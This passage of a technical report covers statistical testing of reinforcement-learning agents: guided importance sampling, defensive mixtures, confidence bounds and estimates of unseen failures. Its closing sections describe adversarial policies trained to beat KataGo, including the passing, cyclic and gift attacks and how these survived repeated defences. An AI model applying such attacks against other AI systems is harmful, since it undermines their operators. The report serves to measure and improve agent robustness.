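For Humanoid, the guided estimator cuts the number of episodes needed from nearly twice the number used in training to about a twentieth of the training number. This reduces the computation from about 350 processor-hours to 10, not counting the time to train the predictor and score the candidates. The guided estimator also did better when the accuracy target was stricter or looser than a factor of three.

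These savings are much smaller than the 198-fold and 3,100-fold savings in failure search. A search can concentrate on the few situations that look most dangerous and stop at the first failure. Estimating p also requires testing situations that look fairly safe, because failures there count toward p. For Humanoid, a factor-3 estimate took under five times as many episodes as finding a first failure with random testing, but about 450 times as many with guided testing.

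It isn't clear how close 34-fold is to the largest possible saving, because that depends on the true f for every pose, which nobody has measured.

### Choosing among 50 checkpoints

Uesato and colleagues also used the guided estimator to look for the most reliable of 50 Humanoid checkpoints, as in the workshop version of their paper. At each point in the evaluation, they selected the checkpoint with the lowest estimated failure probability. When several tied, they reported the result of choosing among them at random.

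After 500,000 random episodes, more than the agent was trained on, 36 of the 50 checkpoints had not failed. If the checkpoints shared the episodes equally, each ran about 10,000. An agent that fails once in 30,000 episodes has a 72% chance of completing 10,000 without a failure, so a clean record is little help in choosing the best of the 36. The guided estimator quickly found failures in the weaker checkpoints and ruled them out. The checkpoint it selected was more than three times as robust as the one random testing typically selected.

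To judge the choices, Uesato and colleagues ran another 160,000 random episodes on every checkpoint, 8 million in total. Two checkpoints never failed, and the researchers counted each as failing once in 160,000 episodes. They consider the threefold advantage conservative, partly because the true failure rates of those two may be lower. The figure is also rough, because a checkpoint that fails once in 100,000 episodes would fail only once or twice in 160,000, so chance strongly affects the measured robustness of the best checkpoints.

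### Protection against a poor predictor

With a bad predictor, importance sampling can need more episodes than random testing. Uesato and colleagues suggest running both estimators side by side. If random testing finds at least several failures, the tester uses its result, and otherwise uses the importance sampling result. This takes at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone. But choosing between the results after seeing them introduces some bias, because the tester keeps the random result only when its failure count is fairly high. If "several" means three, the combined estimate can be up to 27% too high on average, which matters little if the estimate only needs to be within a factor of three of the true rate.

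Mixing the two kinds of test into one proposal avoids this bias. The tester draws a fixed share ε of the tests from P_X and the rest from a distribution S that favours risky situations:

Q(x) = ε P_X(x) + (1 − ε) S(x)

Q(x) is then at least ε P_X(x), so no weight can exceed 1/ε. The proposal can also generate every situation that can occur in normal use, so it satisfies the support condition. In the worst case, the tester needs 1/ε times as many episodes as random testing to get the same variance, which is again twice as many when ε = 1/2.

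Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use the limit on the weights to derive an upper confidence bound on p. The usual bounds for counts don't apply, because a weighted failure no longer counts as exactly 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≤ P̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3ε(n − 1))

where V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. In their main example, one car must brake to avoid hitting the car in front. They calculated which starting situations would be safe if the car braked hard, and then simulated a car with weaker brakes, so that some of those situations ended in a collision. As the number of tests grew, the gap between the bound and the true failure probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n. For a standard bound based on random tests, it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.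 Ten times as many tests therefore narrowed the gap about tenfold with the new method and about threefold with the old one.

Guided tests lose this advantage when the goal is to show that a very safe agent is safe. If no test fails, the first two terms of the bound are zero, and with ε = 1/2 the last term is about 17/n at 95% confidence. For the same number of random tests, the rule of three gives 3/n. Certifying a failure probability below 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 1.7 million guided tests without a failure, compared with 300,000 random ones. Guided tests that find no failures are probably better evidence of safety than this bound implies, because it doesn't account for how dangerous the tested situations were.

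### Legged robots and robot arms

He and colleagues also used their learned risk score, which had helped select training data for the simulated Go2 robot, to measure failure rates. Their tester chooses the starting situation and then, as the robot walks, repeatedly picks the next bump or dip in the ground from 10,000 possibilities. The weight of the whole episode is the product of the weights of these choices. The estimate remains unbiased as long as the tester records the probability of every choice. But a product of many weights can vary enormously, which makes long episodes harder to evaluate this way.

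The original robot failed an estimated 3.58 times in 10,000, based on 119,990 weighted rollouts. At that rate, the same number of random rollouts would have produced about 43 failures. The robot failed at least 681 times in the guided test, since the retrained version succeeded in 681 cases where the original had failed under matching conditions. The raw failure rate was therefore at least about 16 times the weighted one. The final version failed an estimated 1.47 times in 10,000. He and colleagues used the estimator to compare versions of the robot and did not measure how many episodes it saved over random testing.

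They also tested a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. Each trial took a person's time, and they ran only 50. The original controller had an estimated failure rate of 11.15%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. With 50 random trials, the interval would have been about two-thirds wider, so the 50 guided trials were about as informative as 140 random ones.

The effective sample size, (ΣW)² / ΣW², is a common measure of how unequal the weights are. It was only 12.4 for these 50 trials, which makes the test look much worse. But it counts the weights of all trials, while only failures contribute to the estimate. The interval also has a weakness, because He and colleagues calculated it by resampling the 50 trials, so it can't reflect a rare failure with a large weight that never occurred in them.

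### More failures do not always mean a better estimate

*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) similarly combines random and guided tests. A surrogate, which is a failure predictor trained on a different agent, flags situations whose predicted risk is above a threshold. The tester picks a random situation with probability ε and a random flagged one otherwise. The surrogate keeps learning from the results during testing.

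Yang and colleagues tested their method on three simulated tasks: predators chasing prey, agents moving to landmarks without colliding, and a two-legged walker crossing rough ground. With ε = 0.2, the surrogate's average precision (a score that rewards ranking failures above successes) rose from 0.081 to 0.156 for the predators, from 0.119 to 0.592 for the landmark task and from 0.182 to 0.267 for the walker. The guided tests also found failures at a higher rate than random testing. The researchers calculated importance weights, but used them to correct the surrogate's training and did not report an estimate of p.

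We can calculate from their figures how much testing such an estimate would have needed. For any proposal, M equals p times the average weight of the failures that occur in normal use. Random testing gives each failure a weight of 1, so a proposal improves on it only if this average is below 1. Here, failures in flagged situations have very small weights, and all other failures have a weight of 1/ε. If the surrogate flags a share R of all failures, the average weight is therefore slightly above (1 − R)/ε.

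At the end of testing with a fifth of the tests drawn at random (ε = 0.2), the surrogate flagged 24% of failures for the predators, 51% for the landmark task and 27% for the walker. The average weights are about 3.8, 2.5 and 3.7. Estimating the failure rate p from these tests would have taken roughly 2.5 to 4 times as many episodes as random testing, even though the tests found failures much more often. At this ε, the surrogate would have to flag more than 80% of failures for the guided tests to estimate p better than random testing.

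## What happens when the chosen tests miss a kind of failure?

A tester usually runs an importance-sampling test only once. If the proposal distribution rarely samples one kind of failure, that one estimate will probably be too low, even though the estimator is unbiased.

### An unbiased estimate that is usually wrong

Suppose a simulated humanoid has a failure probability p of 1 in 100,000 and can fall forwards or backwards. Forward falls make up 10% of p, and the failure predictor recognises them well, so guided testing produces one forward fall every 100 episodes. Backward falls make up the other 90%, but guided testing produces only one every 100,000 episodes.

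A failure's weight is its rate in normal use divided by its rate in the guided test. That gives 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻² = 0.0001 for a forward fall and 9 × 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁵ = 0.9 for a backward fall. The table shows the results a guided test of 15,000 episodes would give.

| Backward falls in the test | Probability | Estimate of p | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 times too low |
| One | 13% | 1 in 16,000 | 6 times too high |
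| Two or more | 1% | at least 1 in 8,300 | at least 12 times too high |

The probability-weighted average of these results is exactly 1 in 100,000, so the estimator is unbiased. But no single test of this length gives an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate. Getting that close reliably would take several hundred thousand episodes, about as many as random testing needs.

For this to happen, the predictor only has to rate the dangerous situations as average, which isn't a gross mistake. A weight of 0.9 means that the guided test includes those situations about as often as normal use does.

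### Why the usual checks find nothing wrong

In the 86% case, the tester sees about 150 forward falls, all with the same small weight. The standard error calculated from them is 8%, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.84 to 1.16 in a million. The true value is more than 100 standard errors from the estimate. The estimator's real standard deviation is about 280 times the calculated one because nearly all of it comes from backward falls, which are missing from the sample.

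The effective sample size, the measure of unequal weights used earlier for the robot arm, also can't reveal a kind of failure that the tests missed. It ranges from 1, when a single test has all the weight, to the number of tests, when all weights are equal. For the failures alone, it is 150 out of 150. If one backward fall had occurred, it would have dropped to 1.03.

According to *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021), a low effective sample size is a symptom of trouble, but a high one doesn't guarantee that the method works. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) points out that the usual formula never gives less than 1, even for an estimator with infinite variance, for which the correct value would be 0. The formula also depends only on the weights, so when the same set of tests estimates one quantity well and another very badly, both get the same score.

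Another check is whether the weights of all tests, including successes, average about 1. A lower average suggests that the tests missed part of the normal distribution. But if the humanoid always falls backwards from the missed poses, those poses make up only 9 in a million starting situations, so missing them lowers the expected average by only 0.000009.

Testing until the results look stable doesn't solve the problem either. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) analyses the common practice of stopping once the estimated variance is small enough. It proves that this criterion will, with high probability, be met by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, even though the problem can require an exponentially larger sample.

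*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for systems that can fail on two sides. For example, suppose a disturbance follows the standard normal distribution and causes a failure above 4 or below −4. The failure probability is 6.3 in 100,000, half from each side. If the tester centres the proposal on 4, about half of the tests fail, but the chance that a test falls below −4 is less than one in a million billion. After 10,000 tests, the estimate is about 3.2 in 100,000, with an apparent error of 2%. The estimator's true standard deviation is about 21, which is far too large for an estimate of a probability.

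Arief and colleagues observed the same effect in a two-dimensional test problem with two separate danger points. The cross-entropy method, which shifts the proposal towards the most dangerous samples, found only one point when it used a single bell-shaped distribution. Its estimates were consistently about 50% too low, even though its measured relative error was mostly below 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method did well with a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions, but a tester has to know or guess that two are enough.

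*Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) offers a partial check for proposals with several components. The check counts how many components contribute something different, so it can reveal that five components meant to find different failures have all converged on the same one. Like the other checks, it uses only the samples the tester has drawn, so it can't detect a region that no component reached.

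### The defences in the 2018 paper

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if their predictor underestimates the risk of some situations, a limited test will often underestimate p. They argue that guided testing is still a large improvement, because a random test with a practical budget would probably find no failures at all. That is a good argument for using guided testing to find failures, but the comparison is less favourable for estimating p. A random test of 15,000 episodes with no failures shows only that p is below 1 in 5,000, whereas a guided test that misses a kind of failure can give a confident estimate that is ten times too low.

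The paper gives three reasons to expect the problem to be limited. One is that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the risk. But an error that multiplies every prediction by the same number cancels out, as explained earlier. Overestimation would help only if it were especially large for the failures the tester would otherwise miss, and training on weaker agents gives no reason to expect that for failures those agents don't have. Such failures occurred in the *DreamTest* experiments, where finished agents failed in some situations that they had previously handled.

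The paper's next defence is a constant b, or pseudo-count, in the Humanoid predictor. This constant makes the guided test include unfamiliar poses often, and it also limits the weights. If b is 0.1, no weight can exceed 18.

The pseudo-count, which the Driving predictor lacked, protects against failures in unfamiliar poses, but a new kind of failure can also occur in a familiar pose. The predictor measures similarity using 16 numbers that it learned from the falls of weaker agents. Two poses that differ in a way that never affected whether those agents fell may get almost identical numbers. The predictor then gives the new failure the same low risk as the harmless poses it resembles.

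The last defence is the parallel random test described earlier. If it finds at least several failures, its result replaces the guided estimate. Running both tests is guaranteed to take at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone. This is a guarantee about efficiency, and it assumes that the tester is willing to continue for as long as random testing would take. The table shows what the random episodes would reveal about the humanoid in the worked example, taking "several" to mean three.

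| Random episodes | Chance of at least one failure | Chance of at least three | Chance of at least one if p were really 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 14% | 0.05% | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 8% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 95% | 58% | 26% |
| 630,000 | 99.8% | 95% | 47% |

If a tester stops both tests after 15,000 episodes because the guided estimate looks precise, the chance of switching to the random result is about 1 in 2,000. The parallel random test is likely to reveal the missing falls only when it runs for close to 1/p, or 100,000, episodes. Guided testing was meant to avoid runs that long.

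The rule also wastes information. If the guided estimate of one in a million were right, even one failure in 15,000 random episodes would be surprising, so the tester should treat a failure as a warning and check what kind it was. Seeing no failures is little evidence that the estimate is right, since at the true failure rate there would be none in 15,000 episodes 86% of the time.

### What it took to check the 2018 estimates

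Uesato and colleagues present the reliability of their estimates as evidence that the tests reach every kind of failure that matters for p. They argue that the variance would be very large if the proposal greatly undersampled some failures. The variance is very large in the worked example, but a tester who runs the evaluation once probably won't see it. Uesato and colleagues have stronger evidence than a single run, because they repeated the evaluation many times and compared the results with a separate measurement of p from random testing. With 15,000 guided episodes, 95% of the Humanoid estimates were within a factor of three of that measurement. The estimator in the worked example would have failed this check every time.

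An estimator can miss some failures and still pass the check. If it never sampled half of them, its estimate would settle at about p/2 and count as accurate. The guided estimator also outperformed random testing at stricter accuracy targets, which makes it less likely that it missed that many failures.

The separate measurement took 20 million random episodes for Humanoid, more than 1,300 times as many as the guided test it was checking. For Driving it took 5 million, compared with 750 for the guided test. A tester who could run that many episodes for every agent would not need the guided estimator. Running them once makes sense to check a method that testers will then use on many similar agents. But the result carries over to a new agent only if the predictor covers that agent's failures equally well, and a new kind of failure could prevent that.

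Testers can check the predictor in fewer episodes by using a weaker checkpoint of the agent. If the checkpoint fails once in 1,000 episodes, random testing can estimate its failure rate to within a factor of 3 in about 4,700 episodes. If the guided estimate disagrees with this one, the tester has found a problem. If they agree, the predictor covers the checkpoint's most common failures, but the kinds of rare failure that remain in the finished agent may make up too small a share of the checkpoint's failures to affect the comparison.

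Checking takes more runs as failures become rarer. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, measuring a probability of one in a billion with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 billion random runs. The researchers avoided this by testing their method mainly on events whose probability they could measure another way, such as a language model's output containing a particular token. The model calculates the probability of each possible next token at every step, so every run contributes to the estimate even if the token never appears. For the rarest of these events, this gave reference values with standard errors of around 1%. But this approach doesn't work for an event like "the agent deletes important files", so accuracy on the test events is only indirect evidence about real failures.

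A common error measure, the average of the squared relative error (estimate/p − 1)², penalizes low estimates far less than high ones. An estimate of zero contributes only 1 to this average, while an estimate 100 times the true value contributes 9,801. In the worked example, the true value of this average is 5.4. If the tester repeats the 15,000-episode test ten times, there is a 22% chance that none of the tests contains a backward fall, and the measured average is then only about 0.8. Ten tests can therefore agree closely and all be too low by a factor of ten. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* instead measures how many powers of ten separate each estimate from the truth, and reports the error that 95% of estimates stay within. By this measure, an estimate ten times too low has the same error as one ten times too high.

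### Limiting the weights

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed the mixture described earlier, which draws a share ε of the tests from P_X so that no weight exceeds 1/ε.

Mixing in tests from P_X helps most when the proposal almost completely avoids a kind of failure. If guided testing produced a backward fall only once in 10 billion episodes, that fall's weight would be 90,000. A 15,000-episode test that happened to contain one would then give an estimated failure probability of 6, although a probability can't exceed 1. If half of the tests come from P_X, the weight stays below 2 and backward falls occur about half as often as in random testing.

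The mixture makes errors less extreme, but it doesn't make them much less likely. A 15,000-episode test would still have a 93% chance of containing no backward falls. In the original example, where the weight was already only 0.9, the mixture only raises the chance of missing backward falls from 86% to 87%, which is the same as with random testing.

### Bounds that allow for missed failures

The limit on the weights is more useful when the tester reports an upper bound instead of the estimate alone. With ε = 1/2 and no backward falls in 15,000 tests, the bound of Dietrich and colleagues is about 1 in 870 at 95% confidence. This is more than 100 times the true value, but it doesn't mislead the tester into thinking that the humanoid falls once in a million episodes. Nearly all of the bound comes from the term that allows for heavily weighted failures that haven't appeared yet.

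The bound holds wherever the failures are, but it requires independent tests, probability formulas for both the normal distribution and the proposal, and a reliable way to tell whether each run failed. It applies only to the simulator and the chosen set of starting situations. Dietrich and colleagues call this set a candidate viable initial set, meaning that the system is supposed to behave safely from any situation in it.

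In the braking example described earlier, the simulated car slowed by 3 metres per second every second instead of the assumed 8, and collided in 0.845% of cases. The other example was a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, that had to stay within certain heights. A statistical model learned where the failures were, but the region it marked missed some of them. The researchers therefore took only 15% of the tests from that region and the rest from the normal distribution. With a million tests, the upper bound on the failure rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for a standard bound based on random tests. The reference value, from 100 million random tests, was 1.37%.

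These examples show that the bound can work with an imperfect map of the failures. But both systems fail about once in 100 runs, so a few hundred random tests would almost certainly have found a failure. The examples provide little evidence about systems that fail once in 100,000 runs.

Arief and colleagues get much lower bounds by assuming that if a situation leads to failure, every situation at least as extreme in all respects does too. For instance, if a car avoids hitting the one in front when that car brakes hard twice, it must also avoid hitting it when either braking is gentler. Under this assumption, one safe test shows that all milder situations are safe too. The method counts all other situations as failures, including untested ones, so a kind of failure that the tests missed raises the bound instead of being left out of it.

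The method then uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of the region outside the boxes. A computer can describe this region exactly, so it can search for the most likely point in each part and aim samples at all of them. The many small boxes give the region a jagged edge, which produces 64 such points in the two-dimensional problem when there should be only two. Arief and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to draw a smoother boundary, and adjusted it until every point it classified as safe was inside the boxes. This reduced the number of points to two and made the bound up to 100 times tighter. The training data came from the same single-distribution cross-entropy search whose estimates were 50% too low.

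They also simulated one car following another for 60 seconds while the lead car randomly changed its acceleration every four seconds. Random testing produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. The simple cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting gave stable estimates, but these were lower than those of the more flexible methods and so were probably too low. The true value is unknown. Arief and colleagues report that their method could check whether the crash rate was below 1 in 100 million with 1,000 simulation runs in about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for random testing.

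That saving depends on the assumption about shape, and Arief and colleagues say only that the car-following task comes close to satisfying it. Other tasks may violate it badly. In the Mountain Car experiments described earlier, the failures were at starting positions partway up the slope, so a safe result from a more extreme position could lead testers to wrongly count those positions as safe. A humanoid that falls when it leans might stay up if it also stretches out an arm.

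The method also assumes that the starting situation and the recorded disturbances fully determine the outcome, with no hidden randomness (Z in the 2018 paper). If the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling from a certain pose, a single safe run doesn't show that the pose is safe, let alone the milder ones around it.

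## Why are the remaining failures rare, and why can they not simply be listed?

If testers had a complete list of the situations in which an agent fails, they would not need to worry about missing a kind of failure. The developer could also check every entry before each release.

An agent's remaining failures may be rare in normal use, hard to find, or impossible to list in full, and these are separate properties. The 2018 Humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, yet guided search found a fall in about 33 episodes, so a rare failure can be easy to find. The simulated drivers of Cornelisse and colleagues collided in 0.44% of unfamiliar scenes. A few hundred random drives are enough to see one collision, but not to list every scene that leads to one.

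### How training makes failures rare

Training tends to remove the failures that an agent meets often. Suppose that an untrained agent can fail in many different ways, that kind i occurs with probability qᵢ per episode, and that the agent learns to avoid each kind for good the first time it happens. A kind survives N training episodes with probability of about e^(−qᵢN), so the expected failure probability after training is

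p ≈ Σ qᵢ e^(−qᵢN)

A kind of failure that occurs once in 1,000 episodes has almost no chance of remaining after 275,000 episodes of training, while one that occurs once in 10 million has a 97% chance.

A single kind of failure contributes at most about 0.37/N to this sum, when its rate is 1/N. The Humanoid agent trained for 275,000 episodes, so each kind of fall could contribute at most about 1 in 750,000. In this model, a failure probability of 1 in 110,000 would therefore require at least seven kinds of fall. Neural networks usually need more than one example to learn, so in reality fewer kinds could produce the same rate.

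Training leaves only rare kinds of failure, but their combined rate can still be high. If an agent starts with 10,000 kinds of failure that each occur once in a million episodes, about three quarters of them survive 275,000 episodes of training, and the finished agent fails about once in 130 episodes.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. KataGo learns by playing against itself, so Wang and colleagues expected that it would already have encountered any weakness that is easy to discover and learned to avoid it. But *Adversarial Policies* (2019) points out that the opponents an agent meets in self-play are all similar to one another, so some weaknesses remain undiscovered. A failure can survive because the situation that causes it is rare in training,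 even if that situation is common elsewhere.

### Too many situations to check

A track in the 2018 Driving experiment depends on 12 numbers. Trying ten values of each would give a trillion tracks. At roughly ten seconds per episode, driving each track once would take about 300,000 years on one processor, and a dangerous track could still lie between the values tested.

Each episode in the Humanoid experiment started from one of 60 million standing poses, so a tester could in principle try them all. That would take about 1,700 processor-days and 218 times as many episodes as training. If all poses are equally likely, one pass through them would produce about 545 falls on average.

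Those 545 falls make a complete list if every dangerous pose always leads to a fall, which depends on the hidden randomness Z. If each dangerous pose leads to a fall only one time in ten, there are about 5,450 such poses, and a single pass finds about a tenth of them. The tester would then need about 110 passes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall from every one.

Even then, the list would apply to only one version of the agent, because further training can fix some failures and create new ones. An agent can also stop failing in every recorded situation and still fail in others. This happened with one of the five Humanoid agents, which never fell when its training failures were replayed but still failed elsewhere.

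### Fast searches repeat themselves

A tester with a perfect predictor finds a failure fastest by retesting the single riskiest situation. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* leaves the short proof to the reader. If the riskiest situation leads to failure with probability m, every test fails with probability at most m, so the expected wait for a failure is at least 1/m episodes. Retesting the riskiest situation gives an expected wait of exactly 1/m.

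If m, the probability that an episode fails, is one half, the tester needs two episodes on average to see the first failure. After 1,000 episodes the tester has seen about 500 failures, but all of them come from the same situation, so the list of failures still has only one entry.

The 2018 search gets some variety by drawing new candidates for every test, but the more candidates it draws, the more it concentrates on the highest-ranked situations. With 1,000 candidates per test, about 37% of tests use a pose outside the riskiest thousandth, and with 10,000, only one test in 22,000 does. In Humanoid, this increase cut the expected search from 173 episodes to 33, but a kind of fall whose poses rank just outside the riskiest thousandth would almost never appear. A tester who wants variety has to give up some speed, for example by moving to a different part of the range after each failure.

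### Estimating what the tests have not found

Testers can estimate how much of the failure probability belongs to kinds of failure they haven't seen. The Good–Turing estimate does this using the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once.

Suppose a humanoid falls 20 times in a million random episodes, and the tester sorts the falls into kinds.

| Kind of fall | Times it occurred |
|---|---|
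| Forwards | 9 |
| Backwards | 5 |
| Sideways | 2 |
| Four other kinds | 1 each |

With N₁ for the number of kinds that occurred once and n for the number of episodes, the estimated probability that the next episode brings a new kind of failure is

N₁ / n = 4 / 1,000,000

The estimated total failure probability is 20 in a million, so about a fifth of it comes from kinds of failure not yet on the list.

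To see why this works, let pᵢ be the probability of kind i. The chance of not seeing it in n episodes is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the kinds that remain unseen have an expected total probability of

Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The chance of seeing kind i exactly once is n pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected value of N₁, and dividing by n gives

Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − pᵢ in each term, which is close to 1 for a rare failure. For small pᵢ, they are also the same as the sum in the training model. An agent that learns from each kind of failure the first time it happens is left with exactly the kinds that never occurred in training.

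The estimate is rough when failures are few. Its standard error is about √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where N₂ is the number of kinds of failure that occurred twice. Here the standard error is 2.4 in a million, more than half the estimate. If the agent never fails during the test, the estimate is zero, and the tester has to use the rule of three instead.

We also can't tell from the estimate how many kinds of failure are missing. There could be 40 more, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million, or 4,000 more, each with a probability of 1 in a billion. In both cases, we'd expect a million episodes to include about four of them, once each. But random testing would need an average of about 43 million episodes to find all 40, and about 9 billion to find all 4,000.

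The result also depends on what counts as a kind. If the tester treats every starting pose as a separate kind, each of the 20 falls is a kind that occurred once, and the estimated unseen probability is 20 in a million, the same as the estimate of p. A list of exact poses therefore covers practically none of the agent's future failures. This conclusion is correct when poses vary continuously, because the same pose never comes up twice.

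In guided tests, N₁/n estimates the chance that another guided test will find something new, not the chance in normal use, so it needs a correction. Adding up the importance weights of the failures whose kind occurred only once and dividing by n gives the right answer on average. But this corrected estimate has the same weakness as other estimates from guided tests. In the earlier example of a humanoid that can fall forwards or backwards, 86% of guided tests contained no backward falls. The corrected estimate of the unseen probability would be zero in nearly all of those tests, although backward falls made up 90% of p.

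### The rising cost of new kinds

Fuzzing tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme and Falk reported in 2020 that the amount of fuzzing needed grows exponentially with the number of new bugs to be found.

For example, an agent might have five kinds of failure in every tenfold range of probabilities, with five between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, five between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million, and so on. Each tenfold increase in random testing would then reveal about five more kinds. After a million episodes, finding the next five kinds would take another 9 million episodes, and finding the five after that would take another 90 million.

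Seeing known failures again takes much less computation than finding new kinds. With twice as many processors, the tester would see a known failure again in half the time, but would find only about 1.5 more new kinds in the same time as before.

The kinds of failure still missing from the list also contribute less to p as testing continues. In this example, their total probability is about 2.2/n after n episodes. A tester can therefore measure p well without a complete list. But the missing kinds can still cause many failures if people use the agent enough. After 10 million test episodes, an agent that runs a billion times a day would still have about 200 failures a day of kinds not seen in testing.

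Not every agent has such a long tail. If an agent has only a few kinds of failure and none is much rarer than the others, random testing soon finds them all. The number of tests needed to list every kind depends on how likely each one is, and the tester can't know this for kinds that haven't appeared.

### Simple mazes that defeat good navigators

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues changed the structure of mazes to make the human-level navigators mentioned at the start of the report do as badly as possible. According to Kohli and colleagues, the search directly minimised the agent's expected reward and needed only the results from the mazes tried.

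The failures were rare and hard to find by chance, but optimisation could find them. The agents kept failing when many of the walls were removed, so the failing mazes are not isolated cases. If each of 20 walls could be present or absent without helping the agent, one discovered maze would represent 2²⁰ failing mazes, or about a million. Listing them individually would be impractical, but one description could cover them all.

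The study is strong evidence that these failures exist but weaker evidence about how much they matter in normal use, because optimisation can find mazes that the random generator would almost never produce. Even a high chance of failure in such a maze adds almost nothing to p.

### KataGo and the cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. The Go program KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program considers before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, according to Wang and colleagues.

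They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but it couldn't see the network's weights.

An adversary that starts with random moves loses nearly every game against a strong opponent, so it has trouble learning. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early KataGo checkpoint and switched to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. Once it could beat the latest checkpoint, they gradually increased KataGo's search. As in the 2018 experiments, weaker agents provided examples of failure that the finished agent rarely gave.

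The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary's training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the new version.

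Repeating the attack against this defended version revealed a different weakness. The new adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits. Even when KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo, and about 100 times as much as the passing attack.

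The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to exploit the same weakness by studying the adversary's games, and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

The 97% is not the failure probability p, because the adversary chose every move to exploit KataGo, which ordinary opponents don't do. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues know of no earlier case in which anyone exploited these weaknesses. The failure was evidently rare in ordinary play, and finding it took a great deal of computing, but it is easy to repeat.

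### Repairing KataGo one attack at a time

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began setting up 0.08% of its training games with the cyclic attack already under way. The program soon learned to defend against the original adversary. But after more training against the repaired program, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions and also tried two other defences. In the first, they alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and the adversary against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, and trained the new program from scratch to the level of top human players.

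| Program under attack | Attack | Games won by the attacker | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, last adversary of the contest | 42% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
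| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% | 65,536 |

In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo gives up two stones that it plans to take back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. By May 2024, the developers had added positions from the gift attack and the December 2023 cyclic attack to KataGo's training, but a new variant of the cyclic attack still beat it.

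The nine-round contest resembles an attempt to repair every failure on a growing list. The final KataGo beat all eight earlier adversaries, losing only a few per cent of games to attacks it had trained against. New attacks still beat it, although to a human they look almost the same as the old ones, differing in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. KataGo had learned to handle the attacks it trained against but not the general type of attack.

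The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing compared with finding the attack, and they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the remaining vulnerability. In their nine-round contest, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defence, so the main obstacle was the computing needed to find new attacks. As of June 2024, none of the three defences had stopped newly trained adversaries.

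### Describing failures by region

If failures cluster, a tester may be able to describe whole regions of them instead of listing individual situations. The Go results partly support this, because most of the reliable attacks Tseng and colleagues found belong to the cyclic class, which is simple enough to explain to a beginner.

However, some of the clustering may come from the search method, since many of the adversaries started training from the original cyclic one. Two others are more informative because they started from an earlier checkpoint that did not yet use the cyclic attack. One still found a cyclic attack, while the other found the gift attack. The cyclic weakness is therefore easy to find from different starting points, but it isn't the only weakness.

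Different agents also share failures. Ruderman and colleagues found that failures in their mazes carried over to other agents, including some with very different neural networks. The original cyclic adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs. Those rates are low, but the adversary is so weak that it should win almost no games by ordinary play, and people have used the cyclic attack to beat both programs. In the tests of Priority Random Testing, many failures also occurred in regions that people had predicted. A known weakness in one agent is therefore a good place to start testing another.

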